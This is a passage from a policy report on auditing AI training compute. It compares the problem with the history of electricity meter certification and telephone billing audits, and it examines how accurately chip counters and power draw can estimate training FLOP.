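Thomas Edison's company first measured charge with laboratory apparatus in the customer's basement. *Electricity?*, an article by a curator at The Henry Ford, an American museum, describes the apparatus. Two glass jars held zinc sulphate solution, and each contained a pair of zinc plates that the company had already weighed. A small portion of the customer's current passed through the jars, dissolving zinc from one plate and depositing zinc on the other in proportion to the charge. Each month an employee replaced the plates and took the old ones away. The company weighed them and calculated the bill from their change in weight.

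The amounts of zinc were small. One ampere-hour moves about 1.2 grams. If a thousandth of the current went through the jars, 100 ampere-hours of use would move only 0.12 grams, and a weighing error of four milligrams would change the customer's bill by about 3%.

The company housed the jars in a metal case, or later a wooden box with a metal door, and closed it with a lead seal. The seal protected the company against tampering, but customers had no similar protection. Many complained that they could not tell whether the company was overcharging them, because it took the evidence away and did the calculation elsewhere. Hofer reports that they felt shut out of the process. The Edison Tech Center adds that the meter was inaccurate, which may have been a second grievance, but a more precise balance at the company's laboratory would still not have let customers check their bills. A regulator that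 receives a training-compute declaration is in a similar position to these customers.

Chemical meters remained in use in some places well into the 1890s.

### Meters with a dial

Customers were already familiar with gas meters, which had dials they could read and were regulated by law. The *Gasworks Clauses Act, 1871*, in the Irish Statute Book, allowed a gas company to require its customers to use a meter stamped under the Sale of Gas Act of 1859. It also required the company to keep any meter it hired out accurate at its own expense. Hofer writes that electricity meters had to look and work more like gas and water meters before customers would accept them. The mercury-motor meter of the British engineer Sebastian de Ferranti followed this model.

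In a motor meter, electricity turns a rotor that drives a row of dials. The most successful kind was the induction meter, which engineers developed from the late 1880s to measure alternating current. It has two coils, a disk (usually aluminium) and a permanent magnet (Parker, 2025, *ANSI Meter Forms*). The first coil's magnetic field creates circulating currents in the disk, and the second coil's field pushes on those currents and turns the disk. The disk would keep accelerating without a brake, so the permanent magnet slows it by creating further currents in it as it moves past.

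The coils' turning force is proportional to the power P that the customer is using, and the magnet's braking force is proportional to the disk's speed ω. At a steady speed the two balance:

a · P = b · ω, so ω = (a/b) · P

Here a and b are constants that depend on the meter's construction. The disk turns twice as fast when the customer uses twice the power, so the number of turns is proportional to the energy used, and the dials only have to count turns.

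Customer and supplier could now read the same number at the same time, and a sceptical customer could roughly test the meter. Suppose each turn of the meter's disk stands for two watt-hours. If the customer switches off everything except a 100-watt lamp, the disk should take 72 seconds to turn once. A meter that is badly wrong will fail this test, though errors of a few per cent are hard to detect with a household lamp.

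The engineer James Swinburne said in 1892 that a metering error of 2 or 3% could decide whether a supply company made a profit or a loss, as quoted in *Measurement at a Distance* (2009), the online edition of Gooday's chapter on the domestic meter. Swinburne doubted that errors would average out, because meters that gave the same reading at one temperature could differ widely when one hung in a cold cellar and another in a warm hall.

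A visible dial also does not show how the maker adjusted the mechanism behind it. Customers still trust the company for that, as The Henry Ford's curator observes. Gooday argues that agreed units do not remove the need for such trust. He calls it a fallacy to think that universal units and standards are either necessary or sufficient for good measurement, since people with identical apparatus often get different results unless they also share the skill of using it. In the 1860s the industrialist Werner von Siemens and the chemist Augustus Matthiessen each disputed the other's claim to reproduce a standard of electrical resistance to within 0.1%, and the quarrel took decades to settle. Yet when Lord Rayleigh and his colleagues found in the early 1880s that the widely used British unit was 1.3% out, nobody contested the result. Gooday attributes the difference to how much other experts trusted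 the people who had made the measurement.

### Accuracy limits and tests in the United States

The seller usually owned, installed and read the meter. Customers got independent protection when public bodies set limits on meter error and gained the power to test meters. By 1916, 33 American states and the District of Columbia had laws on electricity service, and commissions in 16 states and the District had issued detailed rules. Circular 56 compares these rules and proposes a common set.

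According to the circular, testers could adjust a watt-hour meter to within 1% at both light and heavy load, and 2% was practicable in nearly all cases. Many state laws and city ordinances accepted a meter that overcharged by up to 4%. Even that limit is far narrower than the 30% the European Commission allows in estimates of training compute.

A meter's error changes with the load, which makes a single percentage hard to define. Some states averaged the errors at light and heavy load. Others, including New York, also tested at normal load and gave that result a weight of three. A meter that is 4% slow at light load, 1% fast at normal load and 2% fast at heavy load is 1% slow by the first method and 0.2% fast by the second. The bureau could not say which method was better, so it included both and advised each state to choose one in advance. A fixed method gave the parties a basis for settling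 disputes even though engineers disagreed about which one to use.

The circular also shows why new meters needed testing. Several companies had tested 2,500 direct-current meters at installation, with these results:

| Result at installation | Heavy load | Light load |
|---|---|---|
| Not registering | 0.2% | 1% |
| More than 4% fast | 2% | 15% |
| More than 4% slow | 6% | 25% |
| Within 4% | 92% | 60% |
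| Within 2% | 70% | 40% |

At light load, two in five meters were outside the 4% limit on the day they were installed, and more of these erred in the customer's favour than in the company's. Some operators admitted they did not know that meters could be adjusted.

State rules covered a meter's whole life. A commission approved the design after testing specimens. The company tested meters when it installed them and again at set intervals. A customer who suspected a fault could ask the company for a test, or pay a fee for a referee test by the commission. Other rules governed refunds and corrections to past bills. Some commissions had their own laboratories to check the testers' instruments. The bureau also wanted companies to keep a record for every meter from purchase to scrapping, with its number, its locations, and the date and result of each test. An examiner could then check a disputed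 meter's history as well as its present accuracy.

### Britain's uncertified meters

Britain passed a strict law but largely failed to carry it out. By January 1897, the Board of Trade had approved only three types of meter, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament. No law required periodic tests, and the Board set no margin of error, because local inspectors were supposed to certify each meter as correct. An Act of 1899 confirmed the inspectors' role and ensured that the seller of the electricity did not appoint them. The municipality appointed the inspector if a private company supplied the electricity, and the Board of Trade did so if the municipality supplied it. In 1907 a minister told Parliament that customers could have an inspector test their meters for a fee (Hansard, 1907), but the Board itself had no power to test them.

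Outside London and a few other centres, nobody appointed inspectors. Lord Eltisley admitted this to the House of Lords 37 years later (Hansard, 1936). He could only guess at the reason, suggesting economy or a lack of public demand. By then, companies had installed millions of meters that no official had certified.

In the hot summer of 1934, a small shopkeeper's electricity meter in the East End of London registered 2,000 units. He had never used more than about 450 in a summer quarter or 1,600 in a winter one. He offered to pay what he really owed, but the supplier cut him off, and he sued. The supplier argued that its meter was conclusive, but the county court and the Court of Appeal held that a reading was conclusive only if an inspector had certified the meter. The shopkeeper could challenge the figure because he had years of his own readings to compare it with.

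After the judgment, most of the country's meters had doubtful legal standing. Removing, testing and replacing one cost between ten shillings and a pound, and Eltisley put the total cost at £5 million or £6 million. He argued that the old meters posed little risk to the public, since meters tend to slow down with age and so undercharge. This may have been true on average, but it did not help a customer whose meter ran fast, as the shopkeeper's apparently did.

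The UK Parliament's compromise, the *Electricity Supply (Meters) Act 1936* (1936), created a national body of "competent and impartial" examiners and made suppliers provide the testing apparatus. Existing meters could stay for up to ten years from July 1938, as Hansard (1938) confirms, and their readings counted as evidence but not as proof. The government also gave customers the right to have an examiner settle disputes about these meters, with a decision that bound both sides. Hansard (1936) records a minister explaining, when the bill returned to the Lords in May, that without this right many customers would accept the supplier's figure to avoid going to court. War then interrupted the testing, and Parliament moved the final deadline to 1958, 59 years after the original 1899 Act.

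The duty to test meters on request still exists. Schedule 7 to the Electricity Act 1989, *Use etc. of Electricity Meters* (1991), requires an examiner to test a meter when anyone asks. The examiner checks that the meter is of an approved design and accurate within the legal margins. If the dispute concerns an earlier period, the examiner must also try to determine whether the meter was registering correctly then. This after-the-fact audit gives the parties a basis for correcting old bills. The *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia (2023)* likewise require the electricity company to compare a customer's meter with a standard meter on request. If the two differ by more than 3%, the company must replace the meter and refund the test fee.

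Britain has also let industry do more of the routine work. Both government examiners and authorised examiners employed by manufacturers and repairers may certify new meters, according to *Electricity meter certification* from the Office for Product Safety and Standards. Under the *Meters (Certification) (Fees) Regulations 1988* (BAILII), holders of these authorisations paid the government 15 pence for each meter they certified.

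### Testing by sample

Testing every household meter at regular intervals would be expensive, so Britain now tests samples. Sampling matters most for meters approved under the European rules that took effect in 2006, because these meters have no fixed service life and may stay in use as long as they are accurate. OPSS's *In Service Testing (IST) Handbook* (2024) sets out how suppliers can show that their meters are still accurate.

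Each autumn, OPSS asks suppliers how many meters they have of each kind. It groups meters by maker, model, rating and year of manufacture, and tells each supplier how many to submit. The sample is 50 meters for a group of 1,201 to 3,200, and rises to 200 for a group of more than 150,000. Electricity meters first come up for testing six years after manufacture, and then every six years. The permitted error for an ordinary single-phase household meter depends on its accuracy class:

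| Class | At 1 ampere | At 20 amperes and at maximum current |
|---|---|---|
| A | ±2.5% | ±2.0% |
| B | ±1.5% | ±1.0% |
| C | ±1.0% | ±0.5% |

OPSS judges the whole group from the average error x in the sample and the standard deviation s, which measures how widely the errors spread. The group passes if, at every test load,

(U − x)/s ≥ k and (x − L)/s ≥ k

where U and L are the upper and lower limits and k is 1.70 for a sample of 200. Suppose 200 Class B meters are on average 0.3% fast at 20 amperes. If s is 0.3, the first expression is (1.0 − 0.3)/0.3, or 2.3, and the group passes at that load. If s is 0.45, it is about 1.6, and the group fails although the average has not changed. The wider spread suggests that too many of the meters still on customers' walls are outside the limit.

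OPSS normally orders a second sample before it condemns a group of the newer meters. Suppliers then have two years to remove a group that fails. They may instead have their whole stock assessed together, provided at least 95% of it is within the limits. Even then, they must remove any type whose sample indicates that about 10% or more of its meters are outside the limits.

Suppliers control much of the process. They collect the meters, sometimes from stock already out of service, choose and pay the test station, and receive the results before passing them to OPSS. A dishonest supplier could try to send only its best meters. But OPSS decides how many meters to test, accepts results only from stations it has approved, and can audit their records. The stations must calibrate their equipment against national standards and keep its uncertainty within 0.4%. Auditors of training compute could copy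 this division of labour, but they would do better to pick the sample themselves.

Sampling has statistical limits too. The Canadian regulator ISED warns meter owners that passing its sampling plan does not by itself assure them that their meters comply with the law. The method also needs large groups of nearly identical instruments. OPSS considers it uneconomic for groups of 1,200 or fewer, and its *In-service testing for gas and electricity meters* says the statistics would need changing before the scheme could cover the larger meters in factories and offices, of which there are far fewer. A regulator might be able to sample the thousands of identical accelerators in a cluster, but large clusters are too few and too varied for a sample of them to support conclusions about the rest.

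### Conditions for a credible reading

Electricity examiners could settle disputes partly because the kilowatt-hour is a physical unit, so they did not have to ask what the customer had used the electricity for. Under the European rules for training compute, however, whether an operation counts depends on its purpose.

Examiners also had a reference standard. They could run the same current through a customer's meter and a more accurate instrument that another laboratory had checked, then compare the readings. There is still no agreed way to measure training compute that could serve as such a standard.

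The meter sat at the property boundary, on the customer's single connection to the network. It could not measure losses or theft on the network outside, but everything the customer paid for passed through it. A meter reader visited perhaps four times a year and learned only a total, so customers did not have to reveal which appliances they owned or when they used them. AI developers want similar privacy for their model designs and data, but the computation for one model may share a cluster with other work or be spread across several clusters.

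Finally, retesting a meter was cheap, costing at most a pound in 1936. An examiner cannot remeasure last winter's electricity, but can test the meter that recorded it, which is still on the wall with its seal intact, and infer whether the old readings were right. An auditor who arrives after a training run usually has no such meter to test. Repeating a large run would cost millions of dollars, so the auditor has to rely on the developer's records unless someone installed a trustworthy meter before training began.

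## Measuring training compute from power draw and chip counters

Accelerators contain sensors and counters that engineers use to find faults and wasted capacity, and data centres have ordinary electricity meters. None of these is a sealed meter that counts FLOP, but if someone saved the readings during training, an auditor can later estimate FLOP from them. The estimate needs a conversion factor, which depends on what the chips were doing.

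### What accelerators report

An Nvidia accelerator consists of many small processors called multiprocessors (132 in the H100). Each contains tensor cores, circuits that multiply matrices and do almost all the arithmetic in training. Nvidia's *Profiling*, a manual for the company's monitoring software, lists the measurements available from the chips. These include the share of time the multiprocessors had work assigned, the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were active, the share in which the memory was sending or receiving data, and the rate of traffic over the links to other chips. By default the software takes one reading a second.

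Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* adds clock speed, power in watts, and the energy each chip has used since someone last reloaded its driver, the software that operates it. Unlike a household meter, which keeps its total for years, the chip's energy counter restarts from zero at every reload. An auditor who arrives after training therefore needs the readings the operator saved during the run. Gaps in these readings can be innocent, because engineers sometimes pause monitoring to use a more detailed tool that needs the same counters.

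Operators commonly see a figure called "GPU utilisation", which Dell's *PowerEdge*, a troubleshooting guide, defines as the percentage of time in which at least one program was executing on the chip. It does not count operations. A program that runs continuously on a fifth of the multiprocessors therefore produces a GPU utilisation of 100%. A measure of multiprocessor activity would be 20%, but even that includes time spent waiting for data from memory.

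Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, measured how far GPU utilisation can differ from the rate of useful arithmetic. They did almost 3,000 training runs on six types of chip, varying the model, the number format and the batch size (how many pieces of text the chip processes at once). With a batch size of one, the Nvidia chips showed 40% to 55% GPU utilisation but achieved less than 1% of their peak FLOP/s in useful work. With a batch size of 128, GPU utilisation was near 90%, but the A100s achieved only 28% of their peak. AMD's MI210 reported 100% throughout, because its counter registers only whether the chip is busy.

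The Commission defines U loosely enough that a provider could enter the displayed utilization in the hardware-based formula. If the display showed 90% when the chips had achieved 28%, the provider would declare more than three times its real compute.

### Counting operations on the chip

Engineers can count operations directly with a profiler, a tool that records what each program on the chip executes. *Pagoda* (2025), a study of small AI computers, gives the sum:

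FLOP = 2 · (fused multiply-adds) + multiplications + additions

A fused multiply-add performs a multiplication and an addition in a single instruction. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some profilers count it as one FLOP, while chip specifications usually count it as two. An auditor who mixes the two conventions can be wrong by a factor of two.

*Pagoda* counted operations on a workstation because the small computers lacked some of the necessary counters. This was possible since the number of operations depends on the model and not on the chip. Profilers slow programs down, so developers do not leave them on for weeks. *Pagoda* profiled only 20 batches of each workload, and an auditor could similarly count the operations in a few training steps and scale the count up to the full number of steps.

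A lighter method uses the tensor-core counter. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a study by Nvidia engineers, estimate utilisation as

U ≈ A · f / f_max

where A is the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were active, f is the clock speed at the time, and f_max is the maximum clock speed. Each of the H100's 132 multiprocessors can perform 4,096 operations per cycle in 16-bit numbers, at up to 1.83 billion cycles a second, which gives the chip's peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s. If the tensor cores are active in half the cycles and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, utilisation is 40%, or about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

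The formula gives a share of peak speed, which depends on the number format, so an auditor has to know the format to convert the share to FLOP. The counter registers an active cycle the same way in every format. Nvidia's engineers consider this an advantage because they want to find idle capacity in clusters that use many formats. But an auditor who doesn't know whether the developer used 16-bit or 8-bit numbers could misestimate the FLOP by a factor of two, or four if the developer might have used 4-bit numbers.

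The engineers tested the method on 3,500 matrix multiplications of known size, using H100s and the newer GB200. The average error was between 0.6 and 3.5 percentage points, depending on the chip and format. Much of this error came from padding. The chips multiply matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill incomplete blocks with zeros, so they perform more operations than the calculation requires. After a correction for padding, the average error was at most 1.2 points.

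Agreement was weaker on real training jobs. Pedersen and colleagues compared the counters with the training software's own FLOP calculations for 608 jobs on H100s in 2025. Both methods gave an average utilisation of 25%, but for individual jobs they differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the value. On jobs using 768 chips or more, the average difference was smaller, between 0.3 and 4.1 points, or roughly 2% to 12% of the reported utilisation. In a separate test on 6,144 GB200s, covering about 30 days of training in mixed formats, the methods agreed to within one point on average. A run near a legal threshold usually needs a large cluster, so a regulator should give the results for large jobs more weight than the overall average.

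Software errors caused some of the disagreement. For one job on 288 chips, the software reported a utilisation of 54%, among the best in the company's clusters, while the counters gave 26%. The software assumed that parts of the model worked with lists of 2,048 numbers, but the designers had compressed these to 512, so it overstated the FLOP about threefold. A developer relying on it would have overstated its declared compute by the same factor. After the correction, the software gave 18%, still well below the counters' 26%, so comparing the two revealed a large error but did not establish the exact total.

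In another job, the software gave 26% and the counters 34%, because the software had left out recomputed activations, as the European rules allow. A total taken from the counters would therefore have been about 30% higher than the figure the Commission accepts, even though both methods worked correctly.

The operator controls all these counters. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assumes that a protected module on each accelerator could keep a FLOP log from such counters, but an auditor could rely on the log only if the operator could not alter it.

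### From kilowatt-hours to FLOP

An electricity meter outside the chips does not depend on the operator's software. The energy that a training run needs is

E = C · p / (H · U)

where p is the average power per installed chip, and C, H and U are training compute, peak speed and utilisation, as in the hardware-based estimate. An H100 can draw 700 watts. Allowing the same again for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling gives about 1.4 kilowatts. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, 10^25 FLOP takes 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or 6.9 million chip-hours. Multiplying by 1.4 kilowatts gives 9.7 million kilowatt-hours, or roughly 10 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

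The peak speed in this calculation is well documented, but the utilisation is less certain. When Nvidia reviewed a group of its own clusters, training utilisation averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35% to 50% that Pedersen and colleagues describe as healthy. The table shows how the estimate changes with utilisation, number format and chip. It assumes an installed power of 0.8 kilowatts for the A100, twice the 400 watts that its most powerful version draws, and 2 kilowatts for the GB200.

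| Chip and format | Utilisation | Useful FLOP/s per chip | Energy for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | 4.0 × 10^14 | 10 GWh |
| H100, 16-bit | 20% | 2.0 × 10^14 | 20 GWh |
| H100, 16-bit | 50% | 4.9 × 10^14 | 8 GWh |
| H100, 8-bit | 40% | 7.9 × 10^14 | 5 GWh |
| A100, 16-bit | 40% | 1.2 × 10^14 | 18 GWh |
| GB200, 16-bit | 40% | 1.0 × 10^15 | 6 GWh |

These figures assume constant power for each chip, although a chip that does less arithmetic draws somewhat less power. They also assume that 8-bit numbers double the speed, although Pedersen and colleagues measured a speedup of about 1.8 times for large matrix multiplications on the GB200.

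An energy total alone gives only a rough estimate of training compute. Based on the table, 10 GWh could correspond to anything from about 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the training run could be above or below the European threshold. An auditor who also knows the chip and the number format can narrow this range considerably, leaving utilisation as the main unknown.

Erben and colleagues propose an energy check of this kind to the Commission. The regulator would infer hours of chip use from the energy consumed in training, calculate a FLOP total, and compare it with the provider's estimates. The data could come from the documentation that Annex XI requires or from companies' environmental reporting, if it is detailed enough. Erben and colleagues consider such comparisons highly feasible because the regulator can already request the information.

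They also acknowledge that the method cannot detect fraud, because the provider supplies both of the figures being compared. Even honest hardware-based and architecture-based estimates can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues give a gap of more than tenfold as their example of an implausible one. If only gaps that large were rejected, a declaration of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would pass even if the energy figure implied 5 × 10^25. An independent meter reading would help only if the meter measured just the chips that trained the model.

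*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes metering the AI chips alone, so that the auditor doesn't have to estimate the power used by cooling and other equipment. The auditor would multiply the chips' energy use by their efficiency, in operations per unit of energy, to estimate how many operations they performed. The chips' efficiency varies with temperature, cooling and age, so the auditor would need reference measurements.

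### Why energy per operation varies

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the power of a machine as

P = r · F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ is the power that goes to everything else, such as idle circuits and cooling. If r and P₀ were fixed, an auditor could subtract P₀, divide by r and obtain F.

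But r varies, even for one chip. Each operation switches tiny circuits on or off, and r rises with the number of circuits switched and with the square of the supply voltage. That number depends on the numerical format, the values the chip is multiplying, and where the chip fetches them from. An older analysis that Kimpson and colleagues cite put the energy of arithmetic and on-chip memory access at 0.03 to 100 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. For comparison, the 10 GWh estimate works out at 3.5 picojoules per FLOP, including cooling.

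P₀ causes a different problem because it is large. In the measurements by Enskat and Wiesner, the A100 drew 189 watts at a utilisation of 0.4% and 307 watts at 28%. Useful arithmetic rose 70-fold while power rose by only 118 watts. A 5% error in measuring 307 watts is about 15 watts, or 13% of the part that varied with the arithmetic, so a small error in power becomes a larger one in FLOP. In an extreme case, the power of the L4, a smaller chip, rose from 63 to 70 watts while useful arithmetic rose about 45-fold, so its power draw is almost useless for estimating how much training work it did.

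Calibration helps with both problems. When Enskat and Wiesner fitted one straight line per chip to predict power from utilisation, the average error was around 10%. Fitting a separate line for each combination of chip, number format and batch size reduced it to about 1%. The method would be less accurate in an audit. Enskat and Wiesner tested the lines on the same data they had used to fit them, and predicted power from arithmetic, whereas an auditor has to infer arithmetic from power. They also ran each job on a single chip, so their figures omit the power that chips use to communicate during large runs.

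The sensors add errors of their own. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) compared the built-in sensors of more than 70 Nvidia GPUs with an external meter. The error was 5%, or 35 watts on a chip drawing 700 watts, whereas Nvidia had stated an accuracy of 5 watts. On the A100 and H100, the sensor sampled only a quarter of the running time, and repeated runs of the same short program on an A100 gave readings from 80 to 200 watts. *PowerSensor3* (2025) notes that Nvidia's software has also provided instantaneous readings since 2023, though the built-in sensors still sample slowly.

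The missing three quarters probably matter less for a long training run than for a short program, because training repeats similar steps for weeks, so the sensor should eventually sample every part of the cycle. Enskat and Wiesner also found that readings from two other types of GPU closely followed those of external meters under steady load.

### Tests on a Jetson board and two V100s

In 2026, a researcher tried to estimate training FLOP without seeing the training code. The first experiment used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer that draws at most 25 watts. The second used two V100s joined by a fast link. V100s are data-centre accelerators two generations older than the H100.

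The estimator subtracts the energy that went to other tasks and divides the rest by the energy per FLOP:

FLOP ≈ (E − m · M − k · K − q · t) / e

Here E is the energy used above the idle level, M is the amount of data the chips moved to and from memory, K is the amount they sent to each other, and t is the running time. The researcher calibrated the constants m, k, q and e by running workloads with known FLOP and choosing the values that fitted best. The Jetson version had no term for traffic between chips.

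On the Jetson, the researcher calibrated the estimator on 14 small training workloads and tested it on the other 7, repeating this with 200 random splits of the 21 workloads. The average error was 4.5%, but in 59% of the splits the estimate for at least one test workload was off by more than 10%.

The V100 experiment was larger. The researcher prepared 91 workloads that varied in features such as model size, text length and batch size, and used the 88 that kept the GPUs busy at least 80% of the time. Each workload ran ten times. PyTorch, a software library for AI, calculated the correct FLOP count from the sizes of the matrices. The researcher then calibrated the estimator on a random two thirds of the workloads and tested it on the rest, again repeating the process 200 times.

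| Estimator for the V100s | Median error |
|---|---|
| Formula with power, memory activity and link traffic | 15.1% |
| Formula with power and memory activity | 15.1% |
| Formula with power only | 12.9% |
| Small neural network with all three signals | 10.4% |

The formula worked better without the memory and link readings, perhaps because the constants for those readings had fitted chance patterns in the calibration workloads. This favors outside metering, because power is the easiest of the three signals to measure without the operator's help. But the experiment took its power readings from the V100s' own sensors through Nvidia's software, so it did not test an independent meter.

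The experiments were also easier than an audit. The models trained on random data, and since r depends on the values being multiplied, real text might require different constants. All the V100 workloads used 16-bit numbers and all the Jetson workloads used 32-bit numbers, which removed one of the largest sources of uncertainty. The researcher calibrated and tested each estimator on the same machine, and neither machine resembled a cluster of thousands of chips. The V100 estimator's errors rose on workloads meant to mislead it. Kimpson and colleagues conclude from measurements on A100s that power readings alone constrain hidden compute only weakly.

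### Errors that do not average out

The best V100 result, a median error of 10.4%, falls far short of the legal limits for electricity meters, which were 4% in many American rules of 1916 and are 2.5% or tighter for British household meters today. Those limits apply to each meter, whereas half of the estimator's errors were larger than 10.4%. The median is still well within the 30% that the Commission allows for estimates of training compute. An estimator with errors of this size could not settle a dispute about a model just above 10^25 FLOP, but it could expose a declaration that was too low by a factor of three.

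Measuring for longer would reduce only some of the error. Suppose that each hourly reading is randomly 5% too high or too low. Over a 29-day training run, the errors in the 696 readings largely cancel, leaving an error of about 0.2% in the total. But suppose instead that the auditor's figure for the energy per FLOP is 10% too high. The estimate for every hour, and therefore for the whole run, is then about 9% too low. A run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP would be estimated at 9.5 × 10^24, below the European threshold, however long the auditor measured.

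The second kind of error, systematic error, is the main difficulty with energy-based estimates. A training run repeats much the same calculation millions of times, so a conversion factor that is wrong for one step is likely to be wrong in the same direction for nearly all of them. Using more chips does not necessarily help. The errors of 10,000 sensors will mostly cancel if they fall in different directions, but not if a design flaw makes all the sensors read low. Swinburne had the same concern about household meters.

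The remedy is to calibrate under the same conditions as the run. A developer that had kept its training program could run a few steps of it on the same type of chip and in the same number format, while a profiler counted the operations and an outside meter measured the energy. This would resemble an electricity examiner's test of a customer's meter against a reference instrument. The auditor could then estimate the original run's compute by dividing its metered energy by the measured energy per FLOP. The estimate's accuracy would depend on how closely the test matched the run, and after training most of the evidence for that match is in the developer's own records.

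## Auditing the records behind telephone bills and training runs

Auditors of telephone bills face the same difficulty, because most of the evidence is in the telephone company's own records. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, gave this as a reason for special billing rules in its *Review of the Metering and Billing Direction* (2014). Telephone customers have no meter at home, as gas and electricity customers do, and tariffs are so complicated that many people have to take their bills on trust.

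A phone bill comes from a chain of records. A telephone switch connects each call and logs when it starts and ends. Software then assigns the log entry to a customer, applies the tariff, subtracts any free allowance and adds the charge to the bill. A payment system collects the money. The bill can be wrong even if the switch timed every call correctly, so British regulators moved from approving meters to auditing the whole chain. A declaration of training compute depends on a similar chain, which runs from the logs of individual computing jobs to a single total.

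### From call meters to billing systems

In June 1988 a minister announced that the British Approvals Board for Telecommunications (BABT) would become an approval authority for the meters in the networks of BT and its rival Mercury (Hansard (1988)). BABT approved systems that met a performance standard, and the British Standards Institution routinely monitored the companies' quality control (Hansard (1989)).

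Oftel, the regulator that preceded Ofcom, issued a standard for metering systems, OTR003, in 1993. It applied to only a few companies, including BT and Cable and Wireless. Oftel proposed wider arrangements in 2000 and revised the standard in 2001. In 2003 it turned the revised text, almost unchanged, into a legal direction. According to Ofcom (2007), those rules were largely designed around a household buying voice calls from a company that ran its own network. By June 2006, 32 companies had joined the scheme, but Ofcom counted only 17 with approval.

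Ofcom replaced the direction in 2008. The new version kept a ceiling on overcharging, set at £1 in every £50,000 billed, or 0.002%. Companies with a turnover below £360 million could instead meet a limit of £600 a month. Ofcom removed these ceilings in 2014, after companies and their auditors reported that services for large businesses and other telephone companies could not meet them. It extended the change to all voice services because it expected rules about processes to suit a wider range of billing systems. These rules were easier to adapt, but outsiders no longer had a fixed error rate at which a billing system failed.

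### What the present rules require

Companies with a relevant annual turnover above £55 million must have their metering and billing systems approved, according to Ofcom's *Metering and billing* (2023). They choose and pay one of three approval bodies, which are private auditors accredited by the UK's national accreditation service. The main text of Ofcom's direction dates from October 2018, with minor changes made in 2021.

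Under Ofcom's 2018 text, a company must describe its whole billing system, identify what could make bills inaccurate, and set out how it will measure errors. The approval body approves these documents, audits the company's processes and receives results every month. It is entitled to access all the people, places, equipment and data it needs. A certificate lasts at most three years. A company needs Ofcom's agreement to change auditor, so that it cannot escape a poor assessment by switching.

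The direction still defines when a single record is wrong. A call's recorded duration is allowed to be off by up to one second or 0.01%, whichever is larger, and a data session's volume by up to 100 kilobytes or 0.01%. Companies count the records outside these limits and average the results over 12 months. The direction suggests methods such as recalculating a sample of bills or looking for bills that differ sharply from a customer's earlier ones. It does not require test calls, in which a tester makes calls of known length and compares them with the bill. In June 2025 Ofcom asked companies to pay particular attention to testing call durations when they introduce new equipment.

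Before each change to their systems, companies must also analyse how it could affect accuracy and revise their list of risks. Errors often begin with a change. In 2018, for example, giffgaff, a mobile company owned by O2, told Ofcom about a billing error that it traced to a change made two years earlier.

A company that discovers an "extraordinary performance failure", a serious departure from its normal accuracy, must tell its approval body within five working days and supply a recovery plan within another ten. It may not profit from the failure, even if it cannot find the affected customers. The approval body reports the most serious problems to Ofcom. When Ofcom proposed this procedure in 2007, it argued that a company should not lose its approval over one catastrophic loss of call records. The general licence conditions behind the direction also require companies to retain records.

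The compulsory rules for household bills cover only overcharging. Ofcom saw little harm to customers in bills that were too low, although critics replied that undercharging also indicates an unreliable system. The rules for wholesale companies, which supply call records to other telephone companies, do cover missing records, because a reseller cannot charge for a call it doesn't know about. Auditors of training compute are closer to the reseller's position, since a developer that wants to avoid regulation will leave operations out.

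### O2's double charges

The mobile operator O2 overcharged departing customers for more than 15 years, and its billing system had official approval for at least part of that time. Ofcom's *Notification granting Approval* (2015) records that BABT had approved the system under the 2014 direction. Ofcom's *Confirmation Decision under section 96C of the Communications Act 2003* (2021) gives the fullest account of the error.

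O2 sent customers a final bill after they cancelled. The bill was supposed to allow for any monthly payment O2 was already about to collect, but it often did not. In one of Ofcom's examples, a customer cancels on 1 January and receives a monthly bill for £20 on 7 January. On 15 January the system produces a final bill for £25, made up of £5 in new charges and the same £20. O2 collects £20 on 22 January and £25 on 29 January, so the customer pays £45 instead of £25.

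This could happen in four ways:

| Period | Cause |
|---|---|
| December 2003 to March 2019 | Staff moved the final bill to a date before the monthly payment |
| March 2006 to April 2012 | The customer cancelled within 14 days before a monthly bill |
| April 2012 to February 2019 | The monthly payment fell due on a Saturday, so O2 collected it on Monday, after producing the final bill on Sunday |
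| April 2012 to February 2019 | The customer cancelled on the same weekend that O2 produced a Saturday monthly bill |

O2 noticed the second problem by November 2011, when it was causing 3,800 calls to customer service a month. In April 2012 it rescheduled final bills for the day after the monthly payment was due. O2 overlooked its own rule about weekend payments, so this fix created the third and fourth problems. O2 also missed the first problem, arranged no refunds and did not check afterwards whether the double charges had stopped.

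O2 compared its payment files with its bills, but the comparison could not reveal the error because O2 collected exactly what it had billed. Nobody audited the accuracy of final bills. Customer service staff corrected some cases by hand, but the complaints system had no category for grouping them.

In February 2019 O2 found the error again while examining a small sample of credits to former customers, a check that was not part of its routine monitoring. It stopped the double charges by 15 March but did not notify BABT until 4 April, and BABT told Ofcom on 12 June. BABT also reported that O2 had not classed the incident as an extraordinary performance failure.

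O2's first report described one cause, 93,259 affected accounts and £959,706 in duplicate payments. Ofcom then noticed that O2's explanation did not match emails from the contractor that ran the billing system. After seven formal requests for information, the total for 2011 to 2019 had risen to 251,545 customers and £40.7 million in overcharges. Customers had paid about £2.4 million of this. Most of the rest was billed to people O2 had disconnected for not paying.

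Ofcom fined O2 £10.5 million, after a 30% discount for admitting liability and settling. The fine covered only the period after May 2011, when the relevant enforcement powers began. The trade website Commsrisk reports in *Anatomy of a Billing Error That Took 15 Years to Resolve* that Ofcom later fined O2 another £150,000 for inaccurate answers during the investigation. Ofcom cited other priorities when it closed its inquiry into whether O2 had followed the metering and billing direction itself.

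### The dispute over independent data

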